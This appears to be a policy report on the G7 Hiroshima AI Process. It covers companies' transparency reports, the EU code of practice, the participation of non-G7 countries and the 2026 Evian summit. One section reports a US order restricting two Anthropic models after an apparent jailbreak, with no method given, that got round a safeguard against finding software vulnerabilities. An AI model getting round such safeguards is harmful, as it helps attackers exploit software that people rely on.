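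The study also found that most answers were general and difficult to verify. Organisations reported red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would let a reader judge the results. Most didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. These weaknesses were partly due to the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something. A company could answer that it had a privacy policy without explaining how it kept personal details out of its training data.

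The news analysis *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) notes another pattern in the OECD's findings: companies often mentioned European Union legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. A practice described in a Hiroshima report may therefore result more from a binding law than from the code, and the reports give no way to separate the two influences.

Participants say that preparing the answers helped them collect scattered policies, settle who was responsible for what, and get departments to agree on terms. This is plausible, since the questions involve legal, security and research teams. But these accounts come from organisations that chose to take part, and Bogen and colleagues warn that both outsiders and participants may come to see the reports as a public relations exercise. Awareness is also limited, as about half of the respondents to the researchers' survey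 had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

The first figures from version 2.0 come from its new questions on agents. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) finds that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents, and that 20 of those report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessments that go beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. This matters because an agent with access to a company's email or payments can do damage that the same model could not do in a chat window. The other 18 may carry out such assessments without having described them.

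### Two answers on risk assessment

The first version of the questionnaire included a question on how organisations test whether a system is fit to move beyond the development stage. This is the question closest to action 1's request for testing before release. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers it with one sentence referring readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a part of its website. Of the eight questions in the section on risk identification, Anthropic answered seven with similar references and the other, on whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, with "yes".

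In these answers, Anthropic says that it publishes material on its risk assessments and where to find it, but not which dangers it tested for, who did the testing, or what result would have delayed a release. Some of this may be on the linked pages, and elsewhere in the report Anthropic points to its technical document on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its latest model at the time. But a company can edit its website at any time, so a reader who follows the links in late 2026 may not find what Anthropic had disclosed in April 2025.

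A company with fewer than ten employees, which OECD staff quote without naming, gave a more direct answer to a related question under version 2.0. It says that for each AI tool, it checks which connections and other tools the AI can reach, and what the AI could do without a person acting. A customer could use that answer, for instance by asking to see the check for a particular product, but it contains no results. Comparing the two answers is also unfair, because the companies responded to different versions of the questionnaire, and assessing a tool's connections is a much smaller job than testing whether a new frontier model could help with biological weapons.

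The contrast fits a wider pattern in the first round. Larger companies with many published documents tended to link to them, while smaller ones more often explained their practices in the report itself. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail in the questionnaire than they could, and rely instead on documents whose content they control.

The length of a company's report is a poor guide to its substance. In Bogen and colleagues' list, Anthropic's report has 10 pages, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60. The report from TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, is 43 pages long, even though the company marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems.

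More specific questions would help more than longer answers. Bogen and colleagues propose asking who has the authority to decide in high-risk situations, how independent the safety teams are of commercial pressure, and at which stage a system needs approval. A company could answer all of these without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### Criticisms and replies

The code is vague partly because governments with different approaches to AI had to agree on it. The G7 includes the European Union, which has a detailed AI law, and the United States, which has preferred to rely on companies' own commitments. A phrase such as "appropriate measures" suits both. The code also explicitly lets each jurisdiction carry out the actions in its own way. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by the legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa, describes the wider policy package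 as a promising sign of international alignment.

Shared headings have some practical value for a company that works in many countries. Salesforce, an American business software company that reported in both rounds, argues in OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that the framework reduces the fragmentation of AI rules. But shared headings don't show the public whether the company's systems are safer, because two developers can give the same answer under the same heading and have very different standards for releasing a model.

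The most serious criticism is that organisations describe themselves, so a careless one can write as confident a report as a careful one. The usual reply is that an audit would cost money and keep small organisations out. That is a reasonable concern for small companies. Three of the first 24 respondents had fewer than ten employees, and people told Bogen and colleagues that, even without an audit, small companies may lack the staff and policy knowledge to take part. The largest developers, however, can afford an outside check, and the dangers at the top of the code's list come mainly from their models. The OECD could keep the simple questionnaire for small companies and ask frontier developers for more evidence.

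Supporters also argue that even unverified reports let customers and competitors see which companies do more, and that companies may improve to avoid looking bad. The first round gave little support for this, since some reports covered whole organisations and others covered single models, which made them hard to compare. Version 2.0 should make comparison easier, but companies may not welcome that. Researchers at the University of Tokyo, who interviewed eleven participants and held a consultation meeting about the framework, met objections to their proposal to score or rank the reports.

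*The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025) finds that neither the G7's principles nor its code mentions gender explicitly. The OECD Recommendation mentions it once, and the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a policy section on it. Cupać accepts that general wording on risk and human rights can cover gender implicitly, and the code does name harmful bias and discrimination. But under the code, a developer can report that it tests for bias without checking results for women separately. Separate checks matter because a facial recognition system can perform well on average and still fail often on dark-skinned women, as researchers showed in 2018.

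### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, covers many of the Hiroshima code's topics in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, so a developer that offers such a model in the EU without signing must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. Developers that ignore the Hiroshima code face no similar requirement.

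The Hiroshima code is less detailed than the EU code on internal responsibility. Action 5 of the Hiroshima code asks for "accountability and governance processes". According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Commitment 8 of the EU code requires a developer to assign four separate responsibilities for serious risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work on them, and providing assurance that the work is sound. The developer must describe this arrangement in its safety framework and give the people involved enough staff, money, information and computing power. Even so, the Commission's publication describes the part on the four responsibilities as the most in need of clarification and offers a detailed checklist for it.

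OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which found that 80 percent of the questions in version 2.0 of the questionnaire concern matters that the EU rules also cover. Of those, 58 percent match strongly or partially, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire. A company that already complies with EU law can therefore reuse its evidence with little extra work. Questionnaire answers are less useful for complying with EU law, because a short answer won't satisfy a regulator that can demand the documents behind it.

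The Hiroshima framework is more open than the EU's system. The OECD publishes every answer in full, so researchers and governments elsewhere can read the reports without asking a company or regulator for access. EU regulators can receive safety documents that the public never sees in full.

Under the Hiroshima code, developers should "work towards" reporting incidents, while the EU's AI Act makes some reports mandatory. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fell under the Act's duty to report, but that future incidents may not.

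## How do countries outside the G7 take part?

The G7 governments and the EU wrote the Hiroshima code among themselves and then looked for ways to involve other countries. A government outside the group can take part in six main ways. Most let it speak, but only membership of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) gives it a formal share in decisions.

| Route | Who chooses the country | Can it speak? | Can it amend or refuse a text? |
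|---|---|---|---|
| One session of a leaders' summit | The host | Yes, in that session | It can't amend the G7's texts, which don't commit it |
| Partner country for the year | The host | Yes, at several meetings | The same, but it can argue its case while officials are still drafting |
| A ministers' meeting | The host | Yes, sometimes in a separate session | It can't amend the ministers' text, which doesn't commit it |
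| Endorsing a finished text | The country itself, if the text is open to others | Not about the wording | It can accept the whole text or stay out |
| Friends Group | The country volunteers, and Japan keeps the list | Yes | It can't amend the Hiroshima texts, but can decline any project |
| GPAI | The existing members, by consensus | Yes | It can do both, because decisions need its consent |

### Guests, partners and late signatories

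Japan invited large emerging economies such as Brazil, India and Indonesia to the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, along with the Comoros and the Cook Islands, which represented their regions. According to Kurtenbach and Yamaguchi's *G7 ‘outreach’ an effort to build consensus on global issues*, the G7 wanted to extend its influence, hear from the Global South and answer the charge that it was an elite club. The leaders also began the Hiroshima AI Process at the summit, but they gave it to their own ministers, so attending the summit didn't give the guests a place in the talks that followed.

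Partner countries attend more meetings and join earlier. In the months before the 2026 Evian summit, France included several of them in its ministerial meetings. Brazil, Côte d'Ivoire, India, Kenya, Morocco and South Korea joined the development ministers on 29 and 30 April, according to *Vice Minister Kim Jina Attends G7 Development Ministers' Meeting* (2026), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministers discussed international partnerships, one of the summit's main themes, and the Korean ministry expected the results to reach the leaders. Outsiders who haven't seen the drafts can't easily judge how much a partner changes the wording at this stage.

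The guests vary from one ministers' meeting to the next. When the digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, the invited countries were Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland, which is to host the next AI summit. They joined the discussions on all four of the meeting's themes, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026). But the G7 (2026) issued the resulting declaration in the name of its own ministers alone. The ministers thanked partner countries for "valuable insights" without saying what these were.

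A government can also endorse a text that others have already finished. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala did this with the declaration of the February 2026 New Delhi AI summit, bringing the number of endorsements to 91, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Late endorsements give the host a larger total to announce, but that total is a poor guide to how many countries influenced the text, because late signatories don't negotiate it.

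### The Friends Group

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group is a more lasting form of endorsement. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched it in Paris on 2 May 2024, at an event alongside the OECD's annual ministerial meeting. It began with 49 countries and regions, "including many OECD members" (Kishida, 2024, *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*). He promised that Japan and the members would work together to implement the guiding principles and the code. Members from outside the G7 were therefore supporting texts they had not negotiated. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined online and said he hoped the Global South would participate, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

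Governments need to do little to join. Members support "the spirit" of the Hiroshima process, and neither the group's membership page nor its action plan mentions a fee, a vote or an admission test. When Australia joined, its Department of Industry, Science and Resources said the Hiroshima framework was consistent with Australia's existing policy and with other principles the country already supported. For Australia, at least, membership was more a statement of agreement than a decision to change policy. The department hoped the group would bring more Indo-Pacific voices into the discussion.

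The group had 53 member countries by September 2024, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). After Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt joined in 2025, it had 57 countries and one region, the EU, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) recorded that October. By August 2026 it had 69 countries and the EU. The membership lists of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications show where the growth came from:

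| Region | October 2025 | August 2026 | New members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 31 | 34 | Moldova, Switzerland, Ukraine |
| Asia | 11 | 15 | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Philippines, Uzbekistan |
| Americas | 7 | 8 | Peru |
| Africa | 3 | 6 | Morocco, Rwanda, Senegal |
| Middle East, with Türkiye | 3 | 3 | None |
| Pacific | 2 | 3 | Papua New Guinea |
| Total countries | 57 | 69 | 12 |

Almost half of the members are still European, including all 27 EU states. All 38 OECD countries now belong, and eleven of the twelve newest members are from outside the OECD. Every Southeast Asian country except Myanmar and Timor-Leste is a member, but only six of Africa's 54 countries are, and India is the only member from South Asia.

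Five of the G20's nineteen countries are absent from the group: Brazil, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. China and Russia are rivals of the G7 and have an obvious reason to stay out of a process the G7 runs. The absence of Brazil and Saudi Arabia is harder to explain, since both belong to GPAI and have therefore accepted the OECD's principles on AI. Brazil did send an observer to the group's 2026 meeting.

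#### The Tokyo meetings

The group first met in person in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. According to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the first day consisted mainly of presentations and visits to the electronics company NEC and a national research institute. On the second day, members presented their AI policies and discussed what they expected from global governance.

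The second meeting, on 15 and 16 March 2026, gave more time to discussion. Participants split into four rooms for about three hours to discuss AI governance and the use of AI in society. The OECD and the World Bank co-hosted the meeting, and the moderators came from those two organisations, the University of Tokyo and a Singaporean government agency.

Only 34 of the group's 66 members at the time took part in the second in-person meeting, whereas 32 of the 38 partner organisations did, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). Japan was the only G7 country represented at ministerial level, alongside Cambodia, Finland, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Peru and Switzerland. Distance may explain part of this, but the group seems to matter more to several Southeast Asian governments than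 to most of the G7 governments, which wrote the code. A third meeting is due in Tokyo on 17 and 18 February 2027.

#### The Action Plan

The 2026 meeting ended with a voluntary action plan for members for the following year, with one part on governing AI and another on using it. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) named who would lead each project, which makes the plan easier to check than most summit texts.

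Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt lead projects. Singapore and Japan are comparing the Hiroshima code with the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) so that companies can see where the two overlap. Singapore also planned a workshop on how openly companies report the performance and safety of chatbots. Thailand's foreign ministry planned a workshop to test a prototype of the OECD's AI policy toolkit and collect Southeast Asian comments on it. The Thai workshop is one of the few places where countries outside the G7 can influence a tool before it is finished.

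Companies and other organisations lead most of the remaining work, and their entries vary in quality. SaferAI, a European non-profit, promised a new workshop by mid-2026 on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI, and Adobe promised a new seminar, also with an approximate date, on labelling the origin of digital content. Anthropic's entry lists documents that the company already publishes, and Autodesk, a design software company, mainly describes its past achievements. Work listed in the plan therefore did not necessarily happen because of the Friends Group.

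#### The Partners' Community

The companies and organisations belong to the Partners' Community, which Japan launched at the first Tokyo meeting. It is meant to help member governments apply the Hiroshima texts and to persuade more AI developers to answer the OECD's questionnaire. It grew from 16 organisations in February 2025 to 55 in November 2026. They include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the World Bank and several civil society groups. More than half are Japanese or American.

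Members can still criticise the process. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy group that joined in 2025, told the G7 that year that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* calls for enforceable law based on the Hiroshima principles.

Assessments of the group depend on what people expect from it. In GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the dark side of AI*, published when the group began, David Boling, an analyst at the consulting firm Eurasia Group, called the Hiroshima process a rather incremental attempt at global regulation. Takemi sees more value in the slow pace, arguing in *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue* that repeated meetings, questionnaires and reports gave participants a shared vocabulary and comparable practices. Takemi has advised the Japanese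 government, and her evidence shows that people met and talked but doesn't show that any member changed a policy afterwards. Still, officials who know each other's terms can probably write compatible rules more easily, and a single summit session gives them much less time to learn those terms.

Japan has its own interests in the group. AI is a pillar of its growth strategy, and it wants to build AI "ecosystems" with partner countries, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA’s attendance at the closing ceremony* (2026). These partnerships could help Japanese companies find customers, and they give Japan a reason to keep paying for the meetings when other G7 hosts lose interest.

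### GPAI before and after the merger

France and Canada originally wanted the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) to be more ambitious, an international panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The United States at first declined to join. It became a founding member in 2020, partly to influence GPAI and build a coalition that would isolate China, according to Brookings. The founders dropped the word "panel" from the name because the Trump administration disliked the association with climate change. GPAI started with fifteen members, including India, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea.

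Centres in Montreal and Paris organised GPAI's expert work, so other members felt that the two founders were in control. Governments also found it hard to fund centres that belonged to another government. The founders had told prospective members to expect small or voluntary contributions, and the uncertain budget led to frequent changes of staff. Many experts expected to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that they produce only practical tools. GPAI nevertheless almost doubled its membership in four years, to 29.

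The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with France and Canada that was due to end in December 2023. Talks on a replacement failed, and the members extended the old agreement by six months. A working group then proposed either keeping GPAI's structure and moving the secretariat out of the OECD, or merging with the OECD's own work on AI. The members chose to merge, and GPAI (2024) set out the terms in a concept note that June. The OECD (2024) announced the merger in July, with 44 countries taking part at the start.

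Six of those countries were outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Under the concept note, they gained an equal say in the joint programme, including its projects, working methods and new members. Their annual fee fell from 54,000 to 20,000 euros. The note also provided for arrangements to let their citizens apply for jobs in the secretariat. They can also hold the chair. India and Serbia have held it, and Singapore shared it with South Korea in 2026.

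GPAI lost its independence in the merger with the OECD. At the end of 2023 its ministers had promised to strengthen its "unique and independent identity", and GPAI (2024) recalled that pledge in the declaration that announced the merger. GPAI now follows the OECD's rules of procedure, and its budget is part of the overall OECD budget, which OECD members adopt. Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024) describes it as "just another programme at the OECD", though one in which non-members can influence policy decisions. This was probably a good exchange for a country such as Senegal, which gave up a share in a weak organisation, where France and Canada ran most of the work, for a share in a better-funded one.

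Countries outside the OECD have an equal say within GPAI, but they have no seat on the OECD Council, which decides on changes to the Recommendation on AI. Yet a country must adhere to the Recommendation to join GPAI. It must also show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate qualified experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Existing members decide on applications by consensus, so any one of them can block an applicant.

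At the time of the merger, ministers especially wanted to recruit low- and middle-income countries, and an OECD official told Science|Business that Africa was "a focus". The two countries that have joined since, Malta and Saudi Arabia, are rich. Senegal, which belonged before the merger, remains the only African member. The lower fee has evidently not been enough to bring in more low- and middle-income countries, and the other conditions may be harder for a small ministry to meet.

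The outcome of the GPAI ministers' meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 was a summary by the two chairs. GPAI (2026) listed priorities such as data on computing capacity, the use of AI in agriculture, and a policy toolkit that the OECD is developing with countries outside the partnership. Non-members can therefore contribute to some of GPAI's work, but they have no vote on whether it continues.

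### Training, funds and computing time

Most of the G7's practical help to non-members comes through projects run by a single government or international organisation. At Kananaskis in June 2025, the G7 leaders promised to help close gaps in AI infrastructure and skills in developing countries, invest in locally led innovation and work with local universities. They gave no amounts or deadline for this help, although the same statement set an end-of-year deadline for a plan on AI and energy. They planned to deliver the help by "aligning our efforts" through initiatives that included two existing ones, the AI Hub for Sustainable Development and the Friends Group. "Interested" members also planned to strengthen the AI for Development Funders Collaborative, a group of donors.

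The digital ministers' next declaration, issued in Montreal in December 2025, did little to advance this pledge. It discussed small companies, supply chains and talent within the G7 at length but did not mention the AI Hub (G7, 2025). The later declaration from Paris mentioned the Hub only to say that the ministers would continue to align their efforts through it.

The AI Hub has the most detailed published figures. Italy's industry ministry and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) designed it with African and G7 partners during Italy's 2024 presidency, and the G7 leaders welcomed it on 14 June that year, according to Youth4Climate (2025). It is meant to address Africa's shortage of computing power. Africa has less than 2 percent of the world's data centre capacity, and only 5 percent of its AI innovators can get the computing power they need, according to UNDP's *Time for Africa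 to lead the global AI revolution*.

The hub's main programme gives start-ups six months of computing time, technical advice and help in finding partners. UNDP's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025) offered 20 places to companies that could use computing power immediately and 100 to companies at an earlier stage. More than 300 companies applied for the 120 places. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the hub and Cineca, an Italian computing centre, announced 1.5 million hours for 130 African innovators on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The Standard's *Kenya, Italy hand 130 African startups keys to AI revolution* quotes Italy's ambassador as saying that the hours had already been distributed, and credits Amazon and Microsoft as well as Cineca.

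Shared equally, this would give each innovator about 11,500 hours, or one chip running nonstop for sixteen months. A start-up could use that to adapt an existing model to a local language, for example. The whole amount equals about 170 chips running for a year, far too little to train a frontier model.

By June 2026, the hub had also counted more than $3 million in what it calls "compute cells" (Embassy of Italy in Nairobi, *Africa's AI Builders Go Global*, 2026). That month, African AI companies signed seven partnerships with European companies at an event in Bologna. In the Friends Group's plan, UNDP promised to mobilise far more, $10 billion by 2035, but the plan doesn't identify who would provide the money.

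Eighteen African countries are partners in the AI Hub, but only five of them (Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Rwanda and Senegal) belong to the Friends Group. Ethiopia, Ghana and Tanzania, for example, can receive computing time without joining the G7's policy work. This is generous in one way, since the help doesn't depend on endorsing the Hiroshima code. But it also means that most of the countries receiving help have no regular place to discuss the rules.

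Countries outside the G7 are offered training more often than money or computing power. At the March 2026 meeting in Tokyo, the World Bank announced an AI academy that will give courses in Japan for Friends Group members. Japan's development agency ran an online course for the Global South in 2025 and planned to expand it. Takemi describes a week-long Japanese programme for AI officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries. UNDP expected to help more than twenty countries with AI strategies in 2026, and to give fourteen governments computing access and technical training through the AI Hub. The action plan gives no budgets for the courses, and attendance figures alone wouldn't show whether officials used what they learned.

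### South Korea on each route

South Korea has tried almost all of these routes, with very different standing in each. It has the most power in GPAI, where it is a founding member and the others need its consent. Its science minister co-chaired the February 2026 meeting in New Delhi. It is an ordinary member of the Friends Group. The Korean government leads no project in the 2026 action plan, and the only Korean project leader is Fayston Preparatory School, which is comparing the OECD questionnaire with the rules that schools follow.

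South Korea can take part in the G7 only when the host country invites it. Canada invited it as the only guest country to the digital ministers' meeting in Montreal in December 2025, and France invited it to several tracks in 2026. South Korea's foreign minister attended an expanded meeting of G7 foreign ministers as a guest, according to ANKASAM's *FM Cho departs for Paris to attend G7 foreign ministers’ meeting*. In April, South Korea joined the development ministers' meeting and the officials' preparatory sessions for the first time. Vice Minister Kim Jina argued there for better coordination among donors and their partners, and the OECD and others supported her.

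In May, South Korea took part in the finance ministers' full schedule, also for the first time. Its finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, urged the G7 on 19 May to make AI training and skills in developing countries a key agenda item, according to The Financial News' *Koo Yun-cheol Announces Policies to Boost Domestic Demand and Investment* (2026). Korean officials described the invitation as recognition of the country's higher standing. The invitation let Koo propose a subject, but the G7 members still decided whether to take it up.

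Ten days later, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myeong attended the digital ministers' meeting in Paris. In a session for invited countries, he presented South Korea's new AI law and its vouchers to help small companies adopt AI, Digital Today reported. The G7 ministers did not mention South Korea or its law in their declaration. They welcomed more developing countries into the Friends Group but announced no new money or training for them. Koo had made his request to different ministers, and South Korea had no vote in either meeting.

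## What did the 2026 Evian summit settle about frontier AI, and with whom?

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days before the G7 leaders met at Evian, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two AI models made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all its customers. The leaders had planned a working lunch on how to deploy AI safely, rapidly and effectively. By the time of the lunch, European governments also wanted to know whether the United States would let their citizens use the most capable models.

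### The order of 12 June

The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were Anthropic's newest. Kahn (2026) reports that the Commerce Department acted under national security export controls. Governments normally use such controls to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, but this order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It reached them because American law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) still calls the order unprecedented.

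CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. An online service usually knows its customers' email addresses and payment details, but not their nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI companies to consider whether they now needed controls to check nationality. Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions". Anthropic's other models stayed available.

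The government gave Anthropic no details of its security concern. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), Anthropic understood that officials believed there was a "jailbreak", a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. The safeguard was meant to stop people from using the model to find software vulnerabilities, which helps both attackers and the people who repair the software.

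This explanation comes from only one side. It concerns Fable 5 and doesn't account for the ban on Mythos 5. A jailbreak is also as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, so a ban on foreigners alone makes sense mainly if the government was worried about foreign states.

LBC (2026) reports that Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding" and said that applying the same standard to all developers would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had a commercial interest in saying so, since it was preparing to go public. But testers regularly find ways around the safeguards of frontier models, so a rule that withdrew every model with a known jailbreak would leave few on the market. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) describes the order as a major escalation in a growing dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration.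 That dispute made it harder for other governments to judge how much security motivated the order.

The other G7 governments cared more about the scope of the order than the reason for it. It made no exception for allies, so it treated a French hospital the same as a Chinese laboratory. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) describes the order as realizing a fear that Washington could turn off technology its allies depended on. The ban was still in force when the leaders discussed AI five days later. It is unclear when and on what terms foreign users regained access.

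### The working lunch

President Macron held the AI session on 17 June, the last day of the summit. It brought together the G7 leaders, the leaders of the five partner countries (Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea) and about a dozen heads of technology companies. The companies listed in London Mercury's *Europe pushes AI sovereignty as G7 hosts tech leaders* (2026) include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and a smaller developer from each of the other six G7 countries:

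- Cohere from Canada
- Mistral from France
- Black Forest Labs from Germany
- Domyn from Italy
- Sakana AI from Japan
- Synthesia from the United Kingdom

South Korea and India have AI companies, but none of those companies is on the list. The partner countries were therefore represented only by their leaders, while every G7 country also had at least one company present.

Macron publicly asked the democracies to regulate frontier models together. He also wanted Europeans to have access to the models, according to a diplomat quoted in Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The article reports that Macron had discussed options for access with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

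At his closing news conference, Macron in effect accepted much of the American aim but objected to the American method. He said that governments must keep such models away from authoritarian regimes and from people who might threaten cybersecurity, but that the answer could not be "a lack of cooperation between democracies" (Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*).

According to Newsday (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an "international forum" in which countries would draw up limits for AI, and said that safety should not be left to technology companies. This request for regulation also suited OpenAI, because a company that sells worldwide has reason to prefer one set of agreed rules to sudden national orders like the one its rival had just received. Li (2026), in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, sees a contradiction in the companies' call for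 global rules, because American strategic interests were increasingly shaping those rules.

There is less evidence of what the partner countries wanted. Macron named one contributor, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who confirmed that India would join the effort to protect children online. Macron also included Brazil in the growing agreement on that subject. He did not say that any of the five had requested anything on frontier models. He mentioned "many discussions" with the American government about those models, but not what it had asked for.

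### What the leaders agreed in writing

The G7 leaders unanimously adopted nine texts at Evian, on geopolitical crises, cancer, Ebola, international partnerships, critical materials, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and the safety of minors online. None was devoted to AI, although the text on minors covers digital platforms.

Frontier models have one paragraph, in the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*. The leaders made three requests in it:

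- Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss" the opportunities and potential risks of AI, including in the financial sector, and consider its effects on productivity and jobs. They should do so with financial supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies.
- The G7's cyber expert group, which consists of officials from financial authorities, should share more information and identify good practices, "as appropriate".
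- Cybersecurity agencies and other institutions should talk more within existing G7 groups.

The paragraph sets no deadline and does not mention testing models, delaying a release, losing control of a system or giving foreigners access. It refers to "recent developments" in frontier models without naming any, so an American official could take this to mean the models' growing ability to find software flaws, and a European one the order of 12 June. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that the leaders would task officials with "assessing" the effects of frontier models, which is a stronger commitment than discussing them.

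Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the growth statement, but Brazil and India did not. This is poor evidence of what either country thinks about AI, because they could not endorse the AI paragraph separately, and most of the statement is about trade and economic imbalances. It criticises "non-market policies and practices", a phrase that G7 governments usually apply to China, and calls on countries with large trade surpluses and deficits to change their policies. Brazil or India could have objected to any of this.

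### What was only announced or discussed

In his news conference, Macron went further than the leaders did in writing, announcing a "platform" on which a number of democracies would set common standards for AI and share findings on its security risks. He said "This is exactly what we have agreed upon" and that ministers would finalise the work in September. But the leaders published no text on the platform, so it is hard to tell which of them agreed, whether the partner countries would belong, or what the standards would cover.

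| Proposal | Source | Result at Evian |
|---|---|---|
| Finance officials discuss the risks and opportunities of AI | Growth statement | G7 leaders agreed, with support from Egypt, Kenya and South Korea |
| The cyber expert group shares more information | Growth statement | The same |
| A platform of democracies sets common AI standards | Macron's news conference | Macron announced an agreement, but the leaders issued no text |
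| Better labelling of AI-generated content | Macron's news conference | Several leaders raised it, and Macron promised to pursue it in Europe |
| "Trusted partners" get access to American models | Press reports | The leaders discussed it and did not adopt it |
| An international forum draws up limits for AI | Altman | A request to the governments |

The trusted partners scheme was the most direct response to the American order. Under it, the United States would let selected foreigners use advanced models from companies such as Anthropic. Reports differ on who the partners would be. The techpartner.news report describes access for foreign countries, while Bloomberg describes deployment through the partners, who could also be vetted companies or public bodies.

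The difference would matter a great deal outside the G7. If the scheme selected whole countries, close military allies would probably qualify first. The Biden administration drew up such a list in its January 2025 rule on AI chip exports. The top category contained eighteen allies, including the other six G7 countries but only one of the five Evian partners, South Korea. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. If the scheme instead selected organisations, a well-secured bank in Nairobi or a hospital group in São Paulo might qualify even if its government had no special relationship with Washington.

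Such a scheme has some advantages over a complete ban. Foreign security teams could use the models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, while the American government could still refuse access to hostile states. Companies would also find it easier to check a short list of institutions than every customer's nationality. But the United States would presumably decide who could be trusted, and could later reverse its decisions. European governments would regain access to the models without reducing the dependence that worried them. According to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), reducing American dominance was one of their aims at the summit.

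### Canada's proposal and the October meeting

Canada proposed a technology stability board in September. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he’s working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis. Mark Carney chaired it before he became Canada's prime minister. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, which agree on standards that are not legally binding and review how well each country applies them. A similar board for AI would have permanent staff and a regular way to compare countries, both of which the G7 lacks. It probably could not overrule a decision such as the American access order.

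Canada also worked bilaterally. On 13 October, during Solomon's visit to London, it renewed its AI security partnership with the United Kingdom, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

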